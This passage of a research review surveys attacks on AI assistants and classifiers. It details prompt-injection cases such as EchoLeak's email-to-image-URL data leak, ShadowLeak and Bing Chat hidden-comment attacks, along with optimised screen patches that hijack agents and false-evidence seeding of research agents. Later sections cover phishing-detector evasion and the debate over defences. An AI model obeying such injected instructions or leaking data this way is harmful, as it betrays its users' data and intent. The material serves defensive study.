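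Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the hidden comments of pages on their own computer and then chatted as ordinary users. In one session, the assistant asked about the user's work, obtained a name and urged the user to open a link that contained it. Bing Chat ended the conversation when users typed certain prompts, but not when similar text came from a web page.

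These accounts describe single sessions and give no success rates. The pages were local, so the tests also skipped the step where a search engine has to find the attacker's page. Instructions in code comments influenced GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but had much less effect inside larger programs.

### EchoLeak: from one email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can send email to the people who do. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the research team at Aim Security used such an email to extract internal data:

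1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that contains instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing the text to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about some work topic. Copilot searches the company's data and retrieves part of the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
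4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

Two more safeguards should have prevented the last step. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed some less common ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and that service passed the data on. The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

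The researchers considered using optimised text for the second step. Systems like Copilot often turn each passage into a list of numbers and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so an email about one topic would match few questions. Random changes to the characters can shift these numbers while leaving the text readable to a language model. On a public model from OpenAI, the altered text had a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.7. But the researchers didn't know which model Copilot used for retrieval, so they couldn't compute changes for it. They instead wrote an email that covered many workplace topics in plain language, which was enough for Copilot to retrieve it for various questions.

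Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

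Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that Microsoft issued emergency patches, although the fix took about four months. They say Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration that no criminal is known to have used, though they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

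The attack was less new than these descriptions suggest. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on the same product, which hid data from the user's inbox in a link and asked the user to click it. That attack was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak's main advance was that the user didn't have to click anything. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, noted that similar leaks had already turned up in a dozen products.

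Even so, the "zero-click" attack required the employee to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and Ravia doesn't say how often this happened. The attacker could also steal only what was in the model's input at that moment, which depended on the question.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on OpenAI's research assistant, ChatGPT Deep Research, when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the assistant to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing their contents. The assistant opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and her employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there is no public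 evidence of victims.

### Optimised images on the screen

An image perturbation can carry a command without any readable words for a text filter to detect. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing commands such as mouse clicks. The attacker controls one patch of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or the desktop wallpaper. When the agent takes a screenshot during a harmless task, the patch is meant to make the model write out the attacker's commands, which the software then executes.

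The patch has to survive the agent's input path. A program called a parser first finds the buttons and text on the screen and draws numbered boxes around them. The software then resizes the screenshot and gives it to the model. The attacker's task, slightly simplified, is

$$\min_r \; J\big(f(p,\, q(s+r)),\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad g(s+r) = g(s)$$

Here $s$ is the screenshot, $r$ is a perturbation confined to the patch, $q$ is the resizing step, and $p$ is the text that accompanies the picture, including the user's request. The target $y$ is the full text of the malicious commands. Under the last condition, where $g$ is the parser, the perturbation must not change the boxes. The attacker also has to keep the patch clear of the boxes and use whole-number pixel values.

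Aichberger and colleagues report that their patches could hijack several agents and worked with requests and screen layouts that hadn't been used in the calculation. But the calculation requires the parameters of the agent's model, which an attacker has when the agent runs on an open model. Against a closed one, she would need a patch that transfers from another model. This is probably harder than the transfer attacks on picture descriptions. Those count as a success if the answer is roughly similar, but a small mistake in a command can make it useless.

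Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, measured transfer on a simpler task, in which the agent only has to choose a product. A dishonest merchant alters the photograph of an expensive item so that a shopping agent buys it even though the user asked for the cheapest. The attack changes no pixel by more than about 8/255, half the usual limit in the studies of picture descriptions. The merchant computes the changes on two open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, by minimising

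$$\sum_m \Big[ w_m J_m + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(f_m(v+r),\, c_m) + \beta \cos(f_m(v+r),\, f_m(v))\big)\Big]$$

For each model $m$, the loss $J_m$ shrinks as the model becomes more likely to click on the expensive item. The product picture is $v$, the model's image encoder is $f_m$, and $c_m$ is the encoder's average output for 500 cheap products. The second part moves the encoder's output for the picture toward that average and away from the picture's original meaning. The constants $w_m$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights. On the main test agent, each part alone worked at most 45% of the time, while the two together worked 82% of the time.

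That agent ran on Qwen-VL, and a second agent, which ran on LLaVA-1.6, chose the expensive item 79% of the time. Both are white-box results. On closed models, the rates were lower:

| Change to the shop's screen | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Perturbation computed on Qwen-VL only | 13% | 11% | 9% |
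| Perturbation computed on both models | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Each of the 200 test screens showed only two products, so a model that chose at random would pick the expensive one half the time. The transfer rates may therefore partly reflect confusion rather than control over the choice. Random noise of the same size misled the Qwen-VL agent only 7% of the time, which counts against this explanation, but the comparison on closed models did not include a random-noise test.

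The test also gave the merchant more help than a real merchant might have. They knew the screenshot or the page layout in advance, and the closed models had to make only one click, not complete a purchase. These models date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones. Qian and Kang used only simulated shops. Neither they nor Aichberger and colleagues showed an optimised image working against a commercial agent in ordinary use, though researchers had done so with plain text in EchoLeak.

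### Instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues (2026) looked for planted instructions on real websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, then removed matches such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

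The researchers call the practice widespread, which is hard to reconcile with eight pages in a million. But a search for known phrases misses instructions in unusual wording, and it would probably have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which avoided any mention of AI. The count therefore probably leaves out the most careful attackers.

Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions found in the crawl on their own sites, and many of the instructions were not attacks on users. In the full collection, around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data, around 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

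To find out whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The models followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received plain text, with smaller models the most vulnerable. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which shows whether a sentence belongs to the article or to a hidden field. A developer can therefore reduce the risk somewhat by keeping that structure. But 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so these rates mostly describe crude, recycled wording. They are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by writing text for one product and testing it there first. The study also doesn't establish that any assistant in use obeyed an instruction and harmed its user.

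### Research agents and false evidence

A deep research agent runs many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. An attacker may want it to recommend her product or repeat a false claim. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such agents and related search systems. Of these, 55.9% used simulated or offline material, 32.4% used the live web, and the rest inserted controlled content into real search results. None carried out a full attack on a commercial deep research product, from a planted page to a changed report.

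One reason is that such a test could mislead real users. In one study's simulation, edits of about 13 words to a single forum-type page got it cited in 38–51% of reports by three open-source agents. For OpenAI's and Google's products, the researchers analysed only which pages the agents retrieved and cited. Luo and colleagues also excluded company blogs, where security firms often publish their demonstrations. ShadowLeak reached a commercial research product, but it stole data rather than changing a report's conclusions.

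The review includes an experiment on agenda seeding, Luo and colleagues' name for an attack that contains no instructions. The attacker invents a standard of comparison. Suppose she sells a password manager and publishes pages about a made-up "recovery score" on which her product does well. An agent that reads one of them may treat the score as important, search for it and find only her figures. In 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox, the attacker's product came first in 16–28% of reports. Ordinary prompt injection and text optimized for AI search engines had almost no effect with the same budget.

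The researchers designed both the attack and the sandbox, and commercial agents may choose their sources differently. But the experiment shows a problem with any defence that looks for instructions, because a false fact contains none. The researchers' detector for injected instructions failed against this attack, as did a method that keeps searches close to the original question. Telling the agent to verify claims made its reports less useful. Labelling information with its origin preserved the reports' quality, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the false information over several sites.

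### Limiting what injected content can cause

Since no filter catches every planted instruction, a developer can try to make obedience less harmful. Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak, but each has a price:

| What the developer removes | Why EchoLeak would fail | What the employee loses |
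|---|---|---|
| Outside email | Copilot never retrieves the attacker's text | Answers about messages from customers |
| Internal data, whenever outside email is present | The input contains no internal secrets | Answers that combine the two |
| Outside links and images in answers | The data stays in the chat | Direct links to outside sources |

Blocking requests to outside sites seems least limiting for an office assistant. It is harder for a research agent to do without them, because its job depends on them.

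A milder approach is to keep all three but separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. This takes little effort, but it depends on the model following the right text. Luo and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences against prompt injection.

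CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, enforces the separation between instructions and data outside the model. Luo and colleagues describe it and similar systems as fixing the sequence of actions before reading any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to copy delivery dates from a supplier's emails into her calendar, the system sets the steps in advance: find the emails, extract the dates, and add them to the calendar. If one email also tells the assistant to send a contract to a stranger, the contract is not sent, because the plan has no step for sending files.

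The attacker can still supply a false date, and if the plan includes replying to an address given in the email, she can choose the recipient. Systems that control information flow deal with this second problem by tracking where each piece of data came from, so that a rule can forbid sending an internal file to an address taken from an outside email.

A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are known from the start, but a research agent is useful because it changes its plan based on what it reads. Luo and colleagues conclude that, for such agents, these methods can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research. CaMeL's approach would not stop an agent from recommending the password manager with the invented score.

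When the user has set a clear condition, separate software can check it before the agent acts. Qian and Kang tested this on their shopping agent, under the white-box attack:

| Defence | Agent chose the expensive item | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| Blur | 68% | 92% |
| Encoder trained to resist perturbations | 58% | 93% |
| Separate check before the purchase | 12% | 88% |
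| Check and resistant encoder | 9% | 87% |

The check works much better than the changes to the picture or the encoder, but it raises the error rate on ordinary tasks from 4% to 12%. If all errors are equally harmful, the check is worthwhile only when more than about one shopping task in ten contains an attack. In practice, an agent that stops unnecessarily does less damage than one that buys the wrong thing, which would favour the check. Qian and Kang also concede that an attacker could next target the software that reads the price.

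A developer can also ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, as Trail of Bits recommended after its attacks with resized pictures. This suits payments and outgoing messages, where the user can see the amount or the recipient. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left while the browser displayed an ordinary answer, with no action for the user to approve. The earlier attack on Copilot required the user to click a link, but the link contained the stolen data in invisible characters. A confirmation protects the user only if the product shows exactly what will be sent and where.

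## Phishing pages and spam: what attackers do on live systems

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Phishing is a good place to find out whether criminals also compute perturbations. A phishing page imitates a real company's login page to steal passwords. Criminals publish such pages in huge numbers, and some security companies look for them with image classifiers, so phishers have a motive to fool those classifiers.

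Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Three of the six worked at Meta or the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can report it. They then examined a security company's records.

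### One month of uncertain cases

The company's phishing detector combines several image classifiers, such as one that identifies logos and another that looks for input forms. Together they produce a score, and if the score is too uncertain, the detector passes the page to a human analyst. Phishers get very little feedback from the detector. To test a page, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

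Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most often. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked whether each screenshot could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had found 100 plausible cases among about 4,600 screenshots, or about 2%. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or a background that changes often, as Netflix's does.

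| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Many of the changes make it hard for software to read the company's name in the picture. Phishers have used tricks like these, which don't require computing a gradient, for decades.

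Apruzzese and colleagues can't prove that no phisher used an optimiser, because a screenshot doesn't show how someone made the page. A phisher could blur a logo in an image editor, guessing that this will confuse the software, or run an optimiser that produces something similar. They consider the optimiser unlikely because simple changes already worked, so an attacker had little reason to try anything more elaborate. This conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title. The changes "worked" only in the sense that they made the detector uncertain, and an analyst then looked at the pages.

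A bigger problem is that the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it leaves out both the attacks that worked best and those that failed so badly that the detector blocked them. Suppose a detector blocks pages that score above 0.7, allows those below 0.3 and sends the rest to analysts. An ordinary phishing page scores 0.95. Blurring the logo lowers the score to 0.5, so an analyst sees the page. A successful gradient attack might lower it to 0.05, and the detector would then allow the page without an analyst seeing it. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they may have overlooked very small changes to a logo.

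### Pages that detectors missed

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) partly filled this gap by examining pages that detectors had missed, including those missed by a wide margin. They collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, ran them through research detectors they had retrained, and reviewed 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors.

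Four of the six detectors rely on logos. For these, visible changes such as a missing logo or a different colour accounted for 35–76% of the misses. Some of these changes may not have been attempts to evade detection. For Phishpedia, one of the four, the most common visible change was an outdated logo (19.4% of its misses), and the phisher may simply have copied an old page. When the researchers added more logos from 2016 to 2023 to Phishpedia's reference list, its detection rate for the brands it knew rose from 74% to 88%.

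In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Phishpedia recognises a logo if its similarity to a stored one reaches 0.83. Ji and colleagues examined 206 logos that it located correctly but failed to match, and 190 of them scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest this could indicate deliberate manipulation. The scores are weak evidence of that, because any logo Phishpedia fails to match must score below 0.83, and the range is wide. A cluster just under the threshold would be more suspicious. Phishers also had little reason to target these particular detectors, which were research models rather than the products that protected their victims.

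Another of their experiments helps explain why phishers might not bother with gradients. Ji and colleagues altered the logos on the real pages of 110 brands and paired the pages with misspelt addresses, such as "faceb00k" for Facebook. The figures show how often two detectors recognised the result as phishing:

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
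| Computed perturbation, average of five methods | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Upper or lower case swapped | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Colour changed | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Changing the colour helped the attacker far more than the average computed perturbation, and removing the logo helped most of all. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attacks because the researchers used the same perturbed screenshots for every detector, and an attack computed specifically for Phishpedia might do better. The experiment also didn't measure how many people each page would deceive, and a page with no logo probably deceives fewer. Still, these results give a phisher little reason to compute a perturbation instead of using an image editor.

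Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument on Twitter in 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that computing an adversarial example is relatively easy, but that the attacker also needs a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher in the field, replied that he and his colleagues had never tried to defeat a complete antivirus product and only wanted to show that some kinds of model were much less secure than others.

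### Facebook's four layers

The paper, co-written by David Freeman of Meta, describes how Facebook deals with a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. The spammer has to get past four layers of defence, and the classifier that examines the picture is in the last one.

| Layer | What Facebook checks | What a query attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Many queries in a short time |
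| Access | Whether the user obtained the account or permission legitimately | Fake or stolen accounts to spread the queries over |
| Activity | Whether the user's speed, contacts and mix of actions look normal | Long series of unusual posts, even by hand |
| Application | Whether the post contains forbidden content | A single model to study, since fixed rules and other models may also judge the post |

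The layers also make the system's responses less useful to an attacker. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer stopped her. Facebook may ban her, remove the post, show her a test that is hard for bots, or wait before acting. It may respond differently to the same post at different times.

Account restrictions undermine label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump. If Facebook restricts the account halfway through, every later variation of the picture fails, whatever it looks like. The program treats these failures as information about the picture, but they only add noise. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate how much a flagged picture sets an attacker back, but this covers only part of the problem because their attacker always learns what the classifier decided.

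One of the paper's reviewers objected that a spammer who uploads a picture behaves much like millions of ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that each spam post earns very little, so a spammer has to post a great deal, usually with automated tools. They accept that someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user may get past the activity layer, but expect few spammers to make that effort.

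That reply is convincing for counterfeit sunglasses, but less so when a single post is worth a lot to the attacker. The first three layers also do little against a transfer attack, because an ordinary user could upload one finished picture at normal speed and face only the last layer. The paper explains why query attacks are difficult on Facebook but gives no figures for how much each layer stops.

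### Four perfect scores in an evasion contest

A 2021 contest is a rare record of how people attack several detectors when they can choose their own method. Contestants received the HTML code of ten phishing pages and had to change it without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors returned a probability of phishing for each page, and a page scored one point for each detector whose probability was below 0.1. The maximum score was 70 points, and the number of queries broke ties between teams.

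Four teams reached 70 points:

| Team | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, two people | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second place | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third place, one person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth place | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full submissions. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, published by the organiser, CUJO AI, reports that the company's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked.

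The third-place contestant, Ryan Reeves, used his knowledge of web pages to write JavaScript that rebuilt the phishing page in the browser. He also found a harmless page that all seven detectors accepted, and gradually combined the two. The detectors analysed the HTML, but a visitor would see the page the script built. The winners, two data scientists from Kaspersky, also relied on elaborate changes to the HTML. The fourth team probably left most of the work to a program.

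The winners' attack used the fewest queries but appears to have taken much more time. Reeves finished on day 12 and the winning pair on day 42. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, although two people for 42 days is 84 person-days, seven times as many as Reeves's 12.

Both numbers are upper limits, because the organisers recorded submissions, not hours of work. Nobody outside the winning team knows what its members did before day 31. They later wrote that they had considered copying the detectors with a substitute model but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had used only 343 queries. The leader reached that score on day 41, and seven hours later the Kaspersky team submitted nine pages that fooled every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the team had done so little beforehand.

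The public leaderboard also influenced the results. Once Reeves had a perfect score with 608 queries, anyone who wanted to win had to use fewer. A criminal doesn't have to follow that rule, and might prefer the fourth team's method if the service tolerates 10,000 automated queries and Reeves's if it doesn't. The organisers dropped the emphasis on queries the next year. They made the phishing track harder and allowed "unlimited" queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022*.

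A 2020 Windows malware contest had a similar outcome. Quiring and colleagues won the defenders' part with a system that combined signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers who query the system to refine their files. It detected 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

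These results show that experts can evade detectors without gradients, but not that criminals work the same way. The rules rewarded perfect scores, while a phisher needs only a page that works for a few hours.

### What researchers test and what practitioners monitor

Researchers had mostly studied settings other than phishing and spam detection on live systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. In 80% of the papers, the researchers built a model but none of the software around it.

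Only 20% of the papers tested what the reviewers counted as a real system, and even that figure is generous because it includes tests on very popular public models such as YOLO. None of the papers attacked a system like Facebook's, where ordinary users can't see what the model decides. The share of papers on images did fall, from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021.

Interviews and surveys of practitioners suggest that many companies don't look for adversarial examples, so a lack of reported cases may be weak evidence of how often attackers use them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations and found that most had no tools to protect their models. The participants worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures. Apruzzese and colleagues report that this study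 had hundreds of participants and summarise the general attitude as "Why do so?"

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. None reported monitoring a model for attacks, and almost none had tested one against an attacker before release. Several thought of machine learning and security as completely separate fields. They also described security teams that rarely spoke to the people who built the models.

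These interviews are limited evidence about phishing and spam, because most participants worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, estimating property values or transcribing calls. None of those who described their work mentioned building a spam, phishing or malware filter. Facebook and the company with the phishing detector deal with attackers every day, but a company that forecasts its own sales may have none to monitor.

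A smaller study is more recent but adds little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, whom they found through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The vulnerabilities they described included leaks of private data and devices that could be reverse engineered, and a vulnerability is not yet an attack. (The researchers also surveyed 15 students, but about teaching exercises.)

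### How far the finding still holds

Criminals and pranksters have attacked deployed models, though not necessarily with gradients. Mink and colleagues name three cases:

- Attackers fed misleading files to VirusTotal so that it would classify harmless files as malware.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write discriminatory messages.
- Attackers defeated face recognition at the Chinese financial company Ant Group and impersonated its users.

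Only the third case is evasion, since the other two changed what a model learned. The third case may be the same episode as the Chinese tax fraud, which involved no computed perturbation.

The Gmail attack shows that a gradient can help get malware past a live filter, but researchers carried it out with permission. In 2025, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on web pages that people outside research had written to influence models, mostly in ordinary sentences. Neither result shows how phishers now get past image classifiers.

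The evidence from real phishing pages ends in July 2023, when Ji and colleagues stopped collecting them. Up to then, there is good evidence that simple changes to logos and names were common and often fooled a detector. The evidence that phishers did not compute gradients is weaker, because neither study could show how the pages were made. This evidence does not establish either claim for 2025 or 2026.

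Better evidence could come from the phishers' own software. Many of them use phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake pages, and security researchers regularly obtain copies. Finding an optimiser in a kit would show much more clearly than any screenshot that the kit's author had computed perturbations. Finding no optimiser would be less conclusive, because a phisher could compute the altered logo elsewhere and put only the finished picture in the kit.

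## Which defences deserve research: the competing arguments

If phishers can get past a detector by blurring a logo, a classifier that resists computed perturbations may protect very little. Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some would start from the whole system and the attacks it is likely to face. Others insist on testing every defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. A more modest proposal is to block one easy and likely attack and accept that others will still succeed.

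### Starting from the system

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable change:** she receives an input at random and may change it only in ways no person could detect.
- **Content-preserving change:** she may change it visibly, as long as the content survives, as in the pirated boxing match.
- **Non-suspicious input:** she may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
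- **Content-constrained input:** she may submit anything that carries her payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- **Unconstrained input:** she may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing example of a real product that an attacker could defeat only by making an indistinguishable change to an input. Yet well over fifty defence papers had used rules closest to this case, with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

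To show what such rules leave out, they took a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. They left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged, but put no limit on how much each background pixel could change. A person could still read every digit, and the model got every one wrong. Another attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries. Nobody had claimed the defence would resist changes this large, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but it does show that robustness to small changes may be worthless against an attacker who can make larger ones.

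An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Hardening often makes this easier, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors is less important than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. He would weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are present. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, one hardened model beat the undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

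### When a hardened model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at the AIES conference in 2025, put this trade-off into a formula. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that hardening costs, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

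$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = \big[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big](1-A+z)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}$$

In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. Hardening then pays only if the new model is at least 94.05% accurate. The answer changes a great deal with the other costs and attack rates one could put into the same formula:

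| Cost of a successful attack | Acceptable loss if 1% of inputs are attacks | Acceptable loss if 0.01% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 points | 0.01 points |
| 10 times as much | 8.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 100 times as much | 47.7 points | 0.9 points |

On standard image tests, the best hardened models lose 11 to 17 points of accuracy, so hardening can be worthwhile when attacks are common and expensive. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Their advice that most companies should not harden their models therefore depends mainly on attacks being rare, and they estimated the attack rates by their own judgement. They put the rate of white-box evasion near zero because an attacker would usually have to break in first to get the model's parameters. Gmail is a counterexample, since Google had published the parameters of the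 model it was running.

An operator can estimate the rate of attacks by checking a random sample of predictions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a sample of 300 contains no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of all inputs. Showing with the same confidence that they make up less than 0.01% would take a sample of about 30,000. In both cases, the reviewers would have to be able to recognise an attack.

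Other proposed defences include requiring a credit card or access key before accepting inputs, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. Retraining alone may not be enough. In the Gmail study, about a third of the attacks still worked on a retrained model, although new training data might have lowered that share.

### A case that needed a better model

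Raff and colleagues apply their advice to eight cases. For the Chinese tax fraud, which they put at $77 million, they would have added fingerprints or a cryptographic key issued in person. Either would have made the fraud much harder, even with the same face recognition. They are less convincing on Proofpoint's spam filter. They conclude that no particular measure was needed because other parts of the filter still worked, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own response.

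The antivirus product Cylance is the hardest test of their argument. To reduce false alarms, the company had supplemented its learned detector with a list of features of known harmless files. Researchers extracted the list and inserted strings from it into malware, which the product then classified as harmless. Limits on accounts or queries would not have helped, because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone could study the product on their own computer. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" in this case.

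But Cylance needed robustness to added harmless strings, not to small perturbations. Suppose a detector adds 2 points for each suspicious string, subtracts 1 for each harmless one, and blocks any file that scores 4 or more. Malware with three suspicious strings scores 6. After the attacker adds three harmless strings, it scores 3 and gets through. If the detector can never subtract points, the score stays at 6 however many harmless strings the attacker adds.

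Raff and colleagues cite malware classifiers designed this way, and argue that a defence built for one problem can be stronger and cheaper than a general one. But a detector that ignores signs of harmlessness will probably block more legitimate software, and an attacker can still disguise the suspicious strings.

The case supports Gilmer and colleagues' advice to defend against the changes attackers really make, but it fits badly with the title of Raff and colleagues' paper. Raff and colleagues do allow exceptions, including governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. These exceptions cover many of the organisations most likely to face a determined attacker.

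### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

Security engineers usually expect secrets to leak. Evtimov and colleagues explain that many engineers favour publishing a system's design, because outsiders can then find flaws and the designers have to build something that stays secure after disclosure. But publishing a neural network's parameters also lets attackers compute its gradient, so the developers Evtimov and colleagues observed preferred to keep their designs secret. Evtimov and colleagues still advise planning for attackers who know the defences and adapt to them, although they share Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about small perturbations.

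The record of published defences supports this advice. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that turned out to be weaker than their designers had reported. Three papers exposed them, including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The defences had made errors harder for standard optimisers to find without removing them, so an attacker who understood the defence could still find them by changing her method.

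A defence is suspect if it seems to work better against a stronger attacker. Papernot and colleagues' hardened digit classifier, for example, resisted attacks that used its own gradient better than attacks from a substitute model. A white-box attacker can use a substitute too, so the gradient attacks' lower success rate reflects a poor choice of attack and is little evidence of the model's strength.

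Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested a dozen recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences.

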